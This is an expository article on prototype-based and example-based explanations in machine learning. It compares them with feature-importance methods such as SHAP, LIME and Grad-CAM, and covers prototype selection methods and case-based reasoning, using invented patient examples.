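# Prototype-Based Explanations in Machine Learning

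## Explaining a prediction by features or by examples

A prototype-based explanation accounts for a machine learning model's output by pointing to representative cases that the input resembles. If a model labels a photographed skin lesion as malignant, the explanation shows a typical malignant lesion next to the photograph and gives the resemblance as the reason. The main alternative is feature importance, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. In *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, Bektaş and Gönen (2025) illustrate the contrast with two questions a doctor might ask, which features matter and which past patients the case resembles. They expect the second question to come naturally to clinicians, who often recall typical cases when making a judgment.

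### Classifiers, features and embeddings

A classifier is a model that takes a description of a case and returns a class, such as "heart disease" or "normal", usually with a score for how strongly the case belongs to that class. Features are the separate items in the description. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a primer for clinical researchers, uses a table of 1,189 patients with 11 features each, including age, cholesterol and type of chest pain. Doctors know these features by name. A photograph has only pixels, and a single pixel means very little, so a neural network (a model built from many layers of simple arithmetic) computes its own features from the pixels, layer by layer.

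The output of one of the later layers is a list of numbers, often several hundred, and this list is the input's embedding. It works like a set of coordinates: each input becomes a point, and any two points lie some distance apart. The simplest choice is the straight-line distance,

$$d(x, x') = \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert_2,$$

where $h(x)$ is the embedding of input $x$. Training tends to move inputs that the network treats alike towards each other, so a short distance means, roughly, that the network handles the two in a similar way. Raw pixels carry no such meaning. Shift a photograph sideways by a few pixels and a large share of the pixel values change, although a person sees the same picture.

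Where one measures the distance therefore matters a great deal. In *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of methods that explain a model by showing training examples, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) report that readers learn about the data from neighbours found in the raw input, but little about the model. To learn about the model, readers need a distance that involves it, either through an embedding or through weights on the features. The survey adds that researchers have not settled which of these options is best, or how well any of them reflects a network's inner workings.

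### What an explanation covers and where it comes from

A local explanation accounts for a single output, for example that one patient's predicted risk is low mainly because of their type of chest pain. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all inputs. Across the dataset, chest pain type and the slope of one segment of the heart trace influence predictions most. Neither kind of explanation can replace the other, because a feature can matter a lot across the population but hardly at all for a given patient.

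Explanations also differ in whether they are added after training or built into the model. A post-hoc explanation comes after training, for a model that wasn't designed to provide one. For example, an analyst might train a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and then run a separate program to estimate what each feature contributed. A built-in explanation consists of quantities that the model uses to compute its output, such as the points in a bedside score that adds two for age over 65 and three for low blood pressure. Local and post-hoc explanations are much more common in practice, at least in some fields. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, a systematic review, found that 49 of 61 studies used only local explanations and 46 used only post-hoc ones.

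Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually determined the output. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example of an unfaithful explanation, using models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most such models use age and criminal history but not race. Because race correlates with both, an analyst could fit a second model that uses race and matches the predictions of one of these models fairly well. The second model would produce the explanation that a person will probably be arrested because they are black, which is false of the original model because it does not use race.

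Rudin argues that a perfectly faithful explanation of a complicated model would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and high-stakes decisions call for models with built-in explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, agree that an explanation of a complex model loses information, but they don't accept that a built-in explanation is faithful just because its designers say so. Their example is attention weights, numbers inside language models that researchers first took for a built-in explanation and later came to doubt. They would also measure faithfulness by degrees, since nearly every method fails a pass-or-fail test on some input. Their warning about built-in explanations applies to prototypes because Rudin names reasoning from cases as one form that an interpretable model could take.

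### SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM

Most feature-importance explanations in medical research come from three post-hoc methods. *Explainable AI in healthcare*, a review of 36 studies, counted about 21 that used SHAP, 12 that used Grad-CAM and 11 that used LIME, with some studies using more than one. Explanation by example is rare by comparison. Of the 47 studies in *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* that included any explanation, 31 used Grad-CAM and two used case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by retrieving a past case and adapting its solution.

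SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, outputs one number per feature for one prediction. The numbers add up:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \dots + \phi_M,$$

where $f(x)$ is the prediction, $\phi_0$ is the average prediction and $\phi_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$. To find $\phi_i$, the method reveals the features one at a time, records how far the expected prediction moves when feature $i$ arrives, and averages that movement over all possible orders. In an example from Padmanabhan and colleagues, the average risk is 10% and a patient's is 15%; age adds two points, blood pressure adds four and current medication takes one away. The reader should look for the largest contributions and ask whether they make medical sense. The numbers describe associations that the model learned, so the four points for blood pressure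 are no promise that treating it would lower the patient's real risk.

LIME addresses the same question by building a small stand-in model. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) make many altered copies of the input, such as a text with words deleted or an image with patches greyed out, and run the original model on each copy. They then fit a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The output is a short list of features with weights for and against the prediction. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. Sneezing and headache count for the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor compares this list with their own knowledge before trusting the prediction. The list can also expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which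 every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted it; afterwards three did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) produces a heat map of the image regions that raise a network's score for a given class. It starts from the last layer that still preserves the layout of the image. That layer holds a stack of grids, each marking where the network detected some pattern. The method measures how strongly the class score responds to each grid, averages that response over the whole grid to get one weight, adds up the weighted grids and discards negative values. The resulting map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the networks the paper used. Readers can use it to check whether the network relies on regions that should matter. For a classifier that told doctors from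 nurses, the maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, and a more balanced training set raised accuracy on the test images from 82% to 90%.

How faithful these outputs are depends on the model being explained. When Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to simple classifiers that used at most ten features per prediction, it recovered over 90% of the features the classifiers used. Those classifiers were an easy test, and the results are less clear for a random forest. Padmanabhan and colleagues explain a random forest's prediction for one patient with both SHAP and LIME, and the two disagree. SHAP gives chest pain type the largest downward contribution, −0.15. LIME gives it −0.02 and ranks the absence of chest pain during exercise first, at −0.13. The methods can differ without either being mistaken, because SHAP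 compares the patient with an average and LIME compares the patient with slightly altered copies of the same patient. But a doctor who sees only one chart would not know about the disagreement.

Grad-CAM has a more definite fault. It averages the response over a whole grid, which discards where in the grid the response was strong, so the map can spread beyond the places that affected the score. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) compared it with HiResCAM, a variant that skips the averaging and, for a certain class of networks, provably highlights only locations the model used. The two maps often differed for the same scans and model. According to *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020), the Grad-CAM map can even suggest that the model relied on the wrong organ. Even a correct map shows only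 which part of the picture counted, not how the network interpreted it. Rudin shows an image of a dog for which the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

### One patient explained twice

Suppose a patient is 70 years old and has a blood lactate of 3 millimoles per litre. Lactate rises when tissues run short of oxygen, among other causes, and hospitals watch it in patients who may be getting worse. An invented model computes a risk score from the two features:

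$$\text{score} = 0.03 \times (\text{age} - 60) + 0.5 \times (\text{lactate} - 1).$$

For this patient the score is 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3.

Feature importance assigns 0.3 to age and 1.0 to lactate. The reader learns that lactate supplies about three quarters of the score, and may decide to repeat the blood test first. The reader can also work out that if lactate falls to 2, the score falls to 0.8. That inference is safe only because this model is a sum in which each feature acts alone. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, show that it can fail for other models. In a heart disease model, one patient's predicted risk fell with age when they varied age and held everything else fixed. The SHAP values for age rose with age among similar patients, so a reader could wrongly infer from them that this patient's predicted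 risk would rise too.

Even in the simple case, the two numbers depend on which average patient is used for comparison, a choice the reader may not notice. Lundberg and Lee show that for a sum like this one, if the features are independent, a SHAP value equals the feature's weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average. The values 0.3 and 1.0 assume an average patient aged 60 with a lactate of 1. On a ward where the average patient is 65 and has a lactate of 2, the same patient with the same score of 1.3 gets 0.15 for age and 0.5 for lactate. The reader doesn't learn from either comparison what happens to patients who score 1.3.

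An explanation by example shows the doctor a similar past patient whose outcome is known, such as a 72-year-old with a lactate of 3.2 who deteriorated. The doctor can open the record, see what went wrong and how quickly, and notice differences between the two patients that the model doesn't account for. For example, the earlier patient may have had a spreading infection, while the present one has just had a seizure, which can briefly raise lactate.

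The example leaves out all the information that feature importance supplied, such as the fact that lactate counted for more than age. It also doesn't show how often similar patients deteriorated. If nine equally close patients had gone home well, the doctor would still see only the one who deteriorated. This past patient is a retrieved similar case, the stored record nearest to the present input. Such a case may not be typical of any group, whereas a prototype has to represent a group of cases.

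Which past patient is nearest also depends on how distance is measured. Suppose one other past patient is aged 73 with a lactate of 3, and another is aged 70 with a lactate of 5. In raw years and units, the second is closer to the present patient, at a distance of 2 against 3. But the model gives the first a score of 1.39, close to the present patient's 1.3, and the second a score of 2.3. A search that ignores the model's weights would therefore return the patient with the much higher score.

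The past patient's record plays no part in the calculation either, so deleting it would leave the score at 1.3. Real systems can have the same structure. *Using machine learning for healthcare treatment planning* describes a method for breast cancer in which one model computes the chance of survival and the importance of each feature, and a separate search then finds similar patients to justify the choice of treatment. Bektaş and Gönen outline a model that instead compares a patient with two prototypes, one who survived briefly and one who survived moderately long, and predicts an intermediate risk from the two similarities. Because the comparison produces the prediction, the explanation is built into the model.

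A built-in comparison can still mislead people. In an example from Poché and colleagues, two objects are both red and round, and a person may think they match because of their colour when the model relies on their shape. Better decisions would not prove that a person understood the model either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but they would learn nothing true about how it works. An explanation by example therefore needs separate evidence that the example reflects how the model reached its output and that it helps the reader.

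## What a prototype is and how prototypes are chosen from data

A prototype is a case, or part of a case, that represents a group of cases and that a model or a person compares with new inputs. Explanations can also show other kinds of example, and papers don't always use the names consistently. Seven invented patients, aged 40, 41, 42, 60, 61, 62 and 80, illustrate the differences. The three in their early forties stayed well in hospital and the other four deteriorated. An invented model predicts the outcome from age alone, with a threshold of 51, halfway between the oldest patient who stayed well and the youngest who deteriorated. The model predicts that a new patient aged 75 will deteriorate.

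### Telling a prototype from other examples

The obvious prototypes are the patients aged 41 and 61. Each is in the middle of a group of three, one year away from the other two. The similar case retrieved for the new patient is the 80-year-old, who is nearest in age but has no close neighbours to represent. If the new patient had been 63, the search would have returned the 62-year-old. The retrieved case depends on the input, while the prototypes stay the same until someone chooses a new set.

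An average can represent a group without matching any real case in it. The mean age of the seven is about 55, but none of them is between 43 and 59. The mismatch gets worse with more features. If half the patients in a group have had a kidney removed, the average patient has one and a half kidneys, which matches no real patient's record. Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, make the same point about datasets of English words, where a reader would learn very little from a blend of hundreds of words. Some methods, including neural networks that learn prototypes by gradient descent, allow prototypes that match no real case, but the three selection methods described below normally pick real records.

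A medoid is the real case with the smallest total distance to all the others. For the seven patients, it is the 60-year-old, who is at the edge of the group in their early sixties and is chosen as a compromise between the patients in their forties and the 80-year-old. A medoid makes a good prototype within the right group, as the 41-year-old does for the three youngest patients. K-medoids, an old clustering method, splits the data into K groups and returns the medoid of each.

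The 80-year-old is an outlier, a case far from the rest of the data. A criticism is slightly different. It is a case that a given set of prototypes represents badly, so whether a case is a criticism can change when the prototypes change.

Two more kinds of example depend on the model. Poché and colleagues define a counterfactual example drawn from the data as the closest case for which the model makes a different prediction. For the new patient, this is the 42-year-old, who is 33 years younger. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for non-experts, distinguishes counterfactual examples, which have similar features but a different prediction, from typical examples, which have the same prediction but may have quite different features.

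An influential training point is one that has a large effect on the trained model. Deleting the 42-year-old moves the threshold from 51 to 50.5, and deleting the 60-year-old moves it to 51.5. Deleting either prototype leaves it at 51, so the two most representative patients have no influence on this model. The influential patients are at the edges of their groups.

A mislabelled case is harder to classify. Suppose a copying error marks the 61-year-old as having stayed well. By age, this patient is still the best representative of the early sixties, but a doctor shown the record as an explanation would see a typical patient with the wrong outcome. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) defines prototypes as cases that the model predicts well and criticisms as cases it predicts badly. By that definition, the error makes the 61-year-old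 a criticism, because the model predicts deterioration and the recorded outcome is different. Under the definition used here, the answer depends on which group the case is meant to represent. The 61-year-old represents patients of that age, but not patients who stayed well.

### Prototypes and exemplars in psychology

The word "prototype" comes from research on how people sort things into categories. Posner and Keele proposed in 1968 that people form an impression of a category's central tendency, its prototype, and judge new items by how close they are to it. In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues argued that most natural categories have no strict definition or fixed boundary, and that some members are better examples than others. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin, and people confirm more quickly that a typical member belongs to its category. Rosch and her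 colleagues were disputing an older view that every category has a definition that all its members fit equally well.

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, review two findings that seemed to support the idea that people store a summary of the patterns they learn as well as the individual patterns. People who learn to sort patterns later classify the central pattern, which they have never seen, almost as quickly and accurately as the patterns they practised on. After several days, they have forgotten more about the practised patterns than about the central one.

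Medin and Schaffer showed that people might not need the summary. In their exemplar theory, a person stores only individual items, and a new item brings similar ones to mind. The probability of placing item $x$ in category $A$ is

$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{a \in A} s(x,a)}{\sum_{b} s(x,b)},$$

where $s$ is a similarity between 0 and 1 and the bottom sum runs over all stored items in all categories. A central pattern does well under this rule because it resembles many stored items at once.

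Medin and Schaffer distinguished the two theories by how they combine similarities. Their exemplar theory multiplies the similarities on each feature, so one serious mismatch can outweigh many matches. For example, a mannequin resembles a person in nearly every respect, but people don't classify it as one. Multiplication also favours a close match and a poor match over two moderate ones. Suppose each mismatched feature halves the similarity. A stored item with one mismatch and another with three contribute 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625, while two items with two mismatches each contribute 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Prototype theories of the time added up evidence from separate features, so they would treat the two pairs as equal. In four experiments with geometric shapes and drawn faces, the exemplar theory consistently fitted people's answers better.

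That result is compatible with some theories that use prototypes. *Relation between the Rational Model and the Context Model of Categorization* proves that a model with several prototypes per category, each standing for a cluster of items, becomes Medin and Schaffer's model when every cluster contains a single item. The two theories are ends of a scale defined by how many cases each prototype represents.

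Machine learning methods fall along the same scale. K-means describes each cluster by its average, so it is closest to the classic prototype theory. Looking up similar cases follows exemplar theory. An explanation that shows only the nearest case matches a variant Medin and Schaffer also considered, in which a person relies on the first item that comes to mind. The methods below fall between the two theories because they keep real cases, as exemplar theory does, but only a few.

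### Covering each class with neighbourhoods

Bien and Tibshirani start from three requirements. Every training case should have a prototype of its own class nearby, no case should have a prototype of another class nearby, and there should be as few prototypes as possible. "Nearby" means within a fixed radius $\varepsilon$, so each prototype covers a ball of cases around it. The requirements conflict, and the method minimises a total penalty:

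$$\text{cases left uncovered} + \text{wrong coverings} + \lambda \times \text{number of prototypes}.$$

A wrong covering occurs each time a case lies within the radius of a prototype of another class. The penalty for each prototype, $\lambda$, is usually one divided by the number of training cases, which is small enough that it only breaks ties.

This is a version of set cover, the problem of covering all the points with the fewest available sets. Solving it exactly takes too long on large datasets, so Bien and Tibshirani prefer a greedy search, which takes the best single step each time:

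1. Start with no prototypes.
2. For each case and each class, count the uncovered cases of that class that the new ball would cover. Subtract the number of cases from other classes inside the ball, and subtract $\lambda$.
3. Add the prototype with the highest result, and repeat until no addition gives a positive one.

With the seven patients and a radius of five years, any one of the three youngest covers all three, so choosing the middle one has no advantage. Likewise, one patient in their early sixties covers that group. The 80-year-old is an outlier who covers only one case, but the gain of 1 − 1/7 is still positive, so this patient also becomes a prototype.

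With a radius of 21 years, the 80-year-old's ball contains all four patients who deteriorated and none who stayed well, so this patient becomes the only prototype for deterioration. The 40-year-old becomes the only prototype for staying well, because the balls around the 41- and 42-year-olds contain more patients who deteriorated. The method now represents each group by its most extreme member. Bien and Tibshirani suggest choosing the radius by cross-validation, which tests each candidate radius on data not used to select the prototypes.

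The method uses the class labels, which reduces the effect of the copying error. At a radius of five years, the mislabelled 61-year-old would cover one patient recorded as staying well and two who deteriorated, so the method would not choose this patient as a prototype for staying well.

Bien and Tibshirani tested the method on 7,291 images of handwritten digits from postal codes, using a distance measure that ignores small changes in a digit's slant and thickness. They gave each new image the class of its nearest prototype. Their best result used 3,372 prototypes and misclassified 2.49% of the test images, compared with 3.09% when they used every training image. They caution that 2.49% is somewhat optimistic because it is the lowest error rate among the many radii they tried. The number of prototypes varied widely between digits. The method kept 661 of the 731 twos but only seven of the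 1,005 ones, because people write ones in much the same way.

The first prototype the method chose, an image of a one, covered 986 training images of ones. Each of the 2,914 prototypes chosen after the first 458 was added only to cover itself. These make up about 86% of the set, and they are more like stored cases than prototypes because they represent no group. A penalty $\lambda$ above 1 per prototype would have excluded them, but test error kept decreasing as $\lambda$ was lowered. Someone who wants a readable summary of the digits would do better with the first few dozen prototypes than with the set that classifies best.

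### The Bayesian Case Model

A prototype alone doesn't show which of its features matter. Kim, Rudin and Shah (2015), in *The Bayesian Case Model*, give the example of a moviegoer who can recommend good horror films to someone with the same taste in them, whatever the moviegoer thinks of cartoons. Their model finds clusters in unlabelled data and describes each one by a prototype and a subspace, the set of features that define the cluster.

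The model describes how the data could have arisen. Each cluster has one real case as its prototype and an on-off switch for every feature. If a feature is on, members of the cluster tend to share the prototype's value. In an illustration with cartoon faces, Kim and colleagues give the prototype's value a weight of 51 and every other value a weight of 1. If the prototype is green and there are three possible colours, members of the cluster are green about 96% of the time on average. If the colour feature is off, all three colours are equally likely on average. A case can also draw its features from several clusters. For example, a viewer's horror films may resemble one prototype's and their action films another's.

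An algorithm called Gibbs sampling infers the prototypes and switches from the data. It starts from random guesses and revises them one at a time. In each round, it redraws the cluster that each feature of each case came from, then whether each switch is on, then which case serves as the prototype. Each draw is more likely to pick values that fit the other current guesses. Kim and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds in their tests. The user has to choose the number of clusters in advance.

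In a set of recipes, the model found a chili cluster whose prototype was "Generic Chili Recipe" and whose subspace was beer, chili powder and tomato. On handwritten digits, subspaces included places with no ink. For example, a seven differs from a nine partly because it has no ink where the nine's loop would be. This method is the closest of the three to prototype theory, because a single central case stands for each cluster. The switches also have a counterpart in Medin and Schaffer's theory, in which a person who attends to colour may store very little about shape.

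Kim and colleagues tested the prototypes on 24 people. Each participant matched each of 16 recipes, shown only as a list of ingredients, to one of four to six clusters. For eight recipes, participants saw the ingredients of each cluster's prototype. For the other eight, they saw each cluster's top ingredients according to latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a standard method that describes a cluster by how common each feature value is in it. Both kinds of list were equally long, and half of the participants began with each kind. Participants chose correctly 85.9% of the time with prototypes and 71.3% with LDA, a statistically significant difference. They took about 32 seconds per question either way. They expressed no clear preference, so they seem not to have noticed that the prototypes helped them.

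This is good evidence that a real recipe conveys a group of recipes better than a list of the group's common ingredients. But the experiment left out the subspaces, so it did not test whether highlighting the important features helps. The participants were also learning about clusters in data, and were not shown a model's prediction for a case and asked to explain it.

### MMD-critic

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argue that prototypes alone oversimplify complicated data. Their method, MMD-critic, tries to choose a set of prototypes that resembles the whole dataset, then looks for criticisms. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two sets of points differ.

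It needs a kernel, a function that turns the distance between two cases into a similarity. For the seven patients, let

$$k(x,x') = \exp(-d^2/50),$$

where $d$ is the difference in age. Identical ages have a similarity of 1, a one-year gap gives 0.98, and a 20-year gap gives 0.0003. For a set $S$ of prototypes chosen from $n$ cases, the method maximises

$$J(S) = \frac{2}{n|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j \in S} k(x_i,x_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|^2}\sum_{i \in S}\sum_{j \in S} k(x_i,x_j).$$

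The first term is higher when the prototypes resemble many cases. The second subtracts the average similarity among the prototypes, including each one's similarity to itself, so near-duplicates lower the score.

The 41-year-old's average similarity to all seven patients is (1 + 0.98 + 0.98)/7, or 0.423, because the other four contribute almost nothing. The 61-year-old's average is also 0.423, the 42-year-old's is 0.415 and the 80-year-old's is 0.143. For a pair of prototypes, the first term is the sum of their two averages.

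- Patients aged 41 and 61 score 0.423 + 0.423 − 0.500, which is about 0.35.
- Patients aged 41 and 80 score 0.423 + 0.143 − 0.500, about 0.07. They don't duplicate each other, but the 80-year-old resembles nobody else.
- Patients aged 41 and 42 score 0.423 + 0.415 − 0.990, about −0.15, because they are nearly the same patient.

No other pair does better than 41 and 61. The first term works much like the summed similarity in exemplar theory. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* also explores summed similarity as an account of how typical an item seems to people. The 80-year-old has the lowest sum and so is the least typical of the seven by this measure.

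For the criticisms, MMD-critic uses the witness function, which compares how crowded the data are around a case with how crowded the prototypes are there:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x,x_i) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} k(x,x_j).$$

A large positive value means that the prototypes under-represent the area around $x$, and a large negative value means that they over-represent it. With 41 and 61 as prototypes, $f(80)$ is 0.143 − 0.000 = 0.143. The patients aged 40, 42, 60 and 62 all have values of about −0.075. The method picks the case with the largest absolute value, so the 80-year-old becomes the criticism. When it picks several criticisms, an extra term favours cases that differ from each other.

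Asking for a second criticism would give a poor result here. The remaining values of the witness function are all about −0.075, so the method would return a patient whose age differs by one year from a prototype's and whom the prototypes represent well. *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* (2020) describes criticisms as the cases with the largest values of the witness function. If a user keeps the sign and accepts only positive values, the search stops after the 80-year-old.

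### How the number of prototypes changes the result

MMD-critic also uses a greedy search, adding whichever case gives the highest score at each step. With the kernel above, it produces these results for the seven patients:

| Prototypes requested | Patients chosen | Score $J$ | Strongest criticism | Its witness value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | −0.15 | 41 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 61, 41 | 0.35 | 80 | 0.14 |
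| 3 | 61, 41, 80 | 0.33 | 42, almost tied with 40, 60 and 62 | 0.09 |

With one prototype, the strongest criticism is the 41-year-old, the most typical member of a group that the prototype does not represent. With three, the 80-year-old changes from a criticism to a prototype. Whether a patient is a criticism therefore depends as much on how many prototypes the user requested as on the patient. In the published NIPS reviews of the paper (2016), one reviewer thought that the search for criticisms looked like ordinary outlier detection and wanted a comparison with existing outlier methods. The comparison would have been useful, but the two tasks can give different answers, since the 41-year-old is a criticism but not an outlier.

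The third prototype fills an obvious gap but lowers the score from 0.35 to 0.33, because MMD-critic counts all prototypes equally. The 80-year-old therefore makes up a third of the summary but only a seventh of the data. ProtoDash, which *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (2017) introduced, gives each prototype its own weight. With weights of about 0.42, 0.42 and 0.14, the same three patients score 0.38, almost exactly the same as the full dataset. The weights also show that the first two patients each represent about three times as many cases as the third.

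Jitkrittum (2017), in slides on the paper, gives conditions under which the greedy search reaches at least 63% of the best possible score. One is that adding a prototype never lowers the score, so the drop means the guarantee doesn't cover this example, although the search does find the best pair. The condition is sure to hold when different cases have very low similarity, below about 0.0024 for a dataset of seven, but patients a year apart have a similarity of 0.98.

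### How the choice of distance changes the result

The kernel's width determines what counts as similar. If the kernel is $\exp(-10d^2)$, a one-year gap gives a similarity below 0.0001, so each patient effectively counts as similar only to themselves. All pairs then score about −0.21, and choosing 41 and 42 is as good as choosing 41 and 61. DEEL-AI's *Prototypes*, the documentation for a software library of explanation methods, warns that the width may need careful tuning. A user who wants a classifier can pick the width that classifies best, but a user who only wants a summary has no such test.

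For prototypes, as for retrieved similar cases, it matters whether the user measures distance between raw inputs or through the model, yet Poché and colleagues note that most methods choose prototypes without using the model. If a model treats every age above 62 as 62, the distance between the 80-year-old and the 62-year-old is zero when measured through that model. The prototypes are still 41 and 61, but the 80-year-old's witness value falls from 0.143 to 0.07, and the 40-year-old narrowly becomes the criticism. A doctor looking at the raw ages would see one very unusual patient, but the model's distances would not show this.

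MMD-critic can also run without class labels, as it did for the seven patients. The copying error then doesn't affect the selection, and the 61-year-old appears as a prototype with the wrong outcome. That could help someone checking the data for errors, but it would mislead a doctor who took the record as a reason for a prediction.

### Testing prototypes and criticisms on people

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo ran a small pilot study with photographs of animals. They selected the prototypes and criticisms using embeddings from an existing image network, which represented each photograph as 2,048 numbers. For two dog breeds, the prototypes were ordinary portraits, and the criticisms included dogs in motion, a black-and-white picture and dogs in costumes.

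In each question, a participant saw six groups of related animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and placed a new photograph in one of them. Each participant worked with four types of display. Three had equal numbers of images, and the fourth showed 100 images of each kind of animal.

| What participants saw | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
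| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| All images | 56% | 1.86 |
| Randomly chosen images | 55% | 1.31 |

The study had only four participants, all men, and each answered 18 questions that counted. The gap between prototypes with criticisms and prototypes alone is 12.5 points, but the standard deviations for those two conditions are 20 and 41 points. The study therefore can't establish that criticisms help, and Kim and colleagues planned a larger one. The advantage of prototypes over random images is larger, at 20 points, but comes from the same four people. One participant said the criticisms made it easier to find the defining features in the prototypes, which is a plausible way for criticisms to work.

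Another NIPS reviewer pointed out that randomly chosen criticisms might have worked just as well. The study did not include random criticisms for comparison, so even a clear benefit would not have shown that the witness function picks better criticisms than chance. Like the recipe experiment, the study tested prototypes chosen from data as descriptions of groups, and did not test retrieved similar cases or ask anyone to judge a model's prediction.

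## Case-based reasoning and what prototypes take from it

Case-based reasoning uses remembered cases to solve new problems, whereas the experiments with recipes and animal photographs asked people to match an item to a group. Researchers often describe prototype models as a form of case-based reasoning, and Bektaş and Gönen discuss the two under one heading. The argument that examples suit the way doctors think comes largely from this older field, and so do the first user trials of explanation by example.

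### The four steps of the cycle

Case-based reasoning grew out of the work of Roger Schank at Yale University. In 1982 Schank set out a theory of memory in which reminders of earlier situations are central to solving problems and learning. Janet Kolodner, a member of his research group, used the theory to build CYRUS, a program that answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. CYRUS filed similar episodes under a general description of what they had in common and indexed each one by what set it apart. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, count CYRUS as the first case-based reasoner and describe the method as a cycle of four steps. Later authors still use their description.

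A medical example shows how the steps fit together. *Comparison of the Evaluations of a Case-Based Reasoning Decision Support Tool* (Walsh, Doyle and colleagues, 2008) reproduces sample output from a tool that predicted whether a child with bronchiolitis, a viral infection of the small airways, needed to stay in hospital. The patient in the sample is 1.2 months old.

1. **Retrieve.** The system searches its stored patients and finds an infant of 1.8 months. Before treatment, the earlier infant had an oxygen saturation of 98%, and the present one has 99%. Doctors admitted the earlier infant.
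2. **Reuse.** The simplest way to reuse the earlier solution is to copy it, so the system recommends admission. A fuller system would also act on the differences. The earlier infant's breathing improved after treatment and the present infant's did not, so if the stored plan were one night of observation, the system might extend it to two.
3. **Revise.** Someone tests the solution and repairs it if it fails. If the infant is breathing and feeding well after one night, the doctor cancels the second.
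4. **Retain.** The system stores the infant's record with the corrected plan, ready for the next similar patient.

The observation plan and its correction are invented because the tool's output stops at the recommendation, but real systems have carried out the later steps. CASEY, which diagnosed heart failure, retrieved the causal explanation of an earlier patient's illness and used rules to change it where the two patients differed. When that failed, it ran a slower model of the heart and stored the result as a new case. CHEF, which planned recipes, checked each new recipe against a model of cooking, identified why a step would go wrong and added steps to prevent it. It also recorded the failure to avoid repeating it.

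### What a prototype classifier leaves out

A prototype classifier compares an input with a fixed set of prototypes and turns the similarities into a score for each class. These two steps correspond to retrieval and reuse, the first half of the case-based reasoning cycle.

| Step | Typical case-based reasoning | Prototype classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Searches a store of cases for the best match | Computes a similarity score for every prototype |
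| Reuse | Adapts the old solution to the new problem | Adds up the similarity scores, with weights, for each class |
| Revise | Tests the solution and repairs it | Has no such step |
| Retain | Stores the solved case for later use | Keeps the same prototypes until someone retrains it |

Suppose the infant has a similarity score of 0.8 with a prototype for admission and 0.3 with a prototype for going home. If each score counts toward its prototype's class with a weight of 1, admission wins by 0.8 to 0.3. The score of 0.8 shows that the infant and the first prototype differ, but not whether they differ in age or in response to treatment. A case-based reasoner needs that information to adapt a solution. A class label also leaves little to adapt, because a system can lengthen a hospital stay but can only keep or reverse the label "admit".

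Whether a prototype classifier counts as case-based reasoning depends on which of two senses of the term is meant, and Aamodt and Plaza use both. Their broad sense includes exemplar-based reasoning, in which the class of the most similar past case becomes the answer and the system isn't expected to modify it. They also allow for systems that keep only a limited set of typical cases. One early system, PROTOS, ranked the cases in each category by how prototypical they were and looked at the most prototypical first. In this broad sense, a prototype classifier does case-based reasoning. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, agree, and say that two early networks with built-in prototypes put case-based reasoning into the network itself.

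In the narrower sense, a typical case-based method adapts the cases it retrieves, and a list of feature values with a class label is not a typical case. Aamodt and Plaza call copying a class from one case to another "a trivial type of reuse". In *Position*, Dodge (2022) argues against explanation by similar training examples and similarly complains that such explanations only retrieve and reuse.

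Calling prototype models "case-based reasoning" is defensible in the broad sense of the term, but it is a poor description to give a clinician. A doctor who hears that a model reasons from cases could reasonably assume that it has considered what is different about this patient. "Classification by similarity to prototypes" is more accurate because it doesn't imply this.

### Twin systems

A prototype classifier uses its prototypes to make predictions. In a twin system, a neural network makes the prediction and a separate case-based system finds examples to explain it, so the explanation is post-hoc. In Keane and Kenny's example, the network predicts the price of a house, and its twin, which has the same training data, retrieves similar houses that sold for similar prices.

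To connect the two halves, the designer extracts a weight for each feature from the network and uses the weights when measuring distance. One of the oldest methods, from a Korean group in 1999, is called sensitivity. It sets a feature to zero in every training case and averages the change in the prediction:

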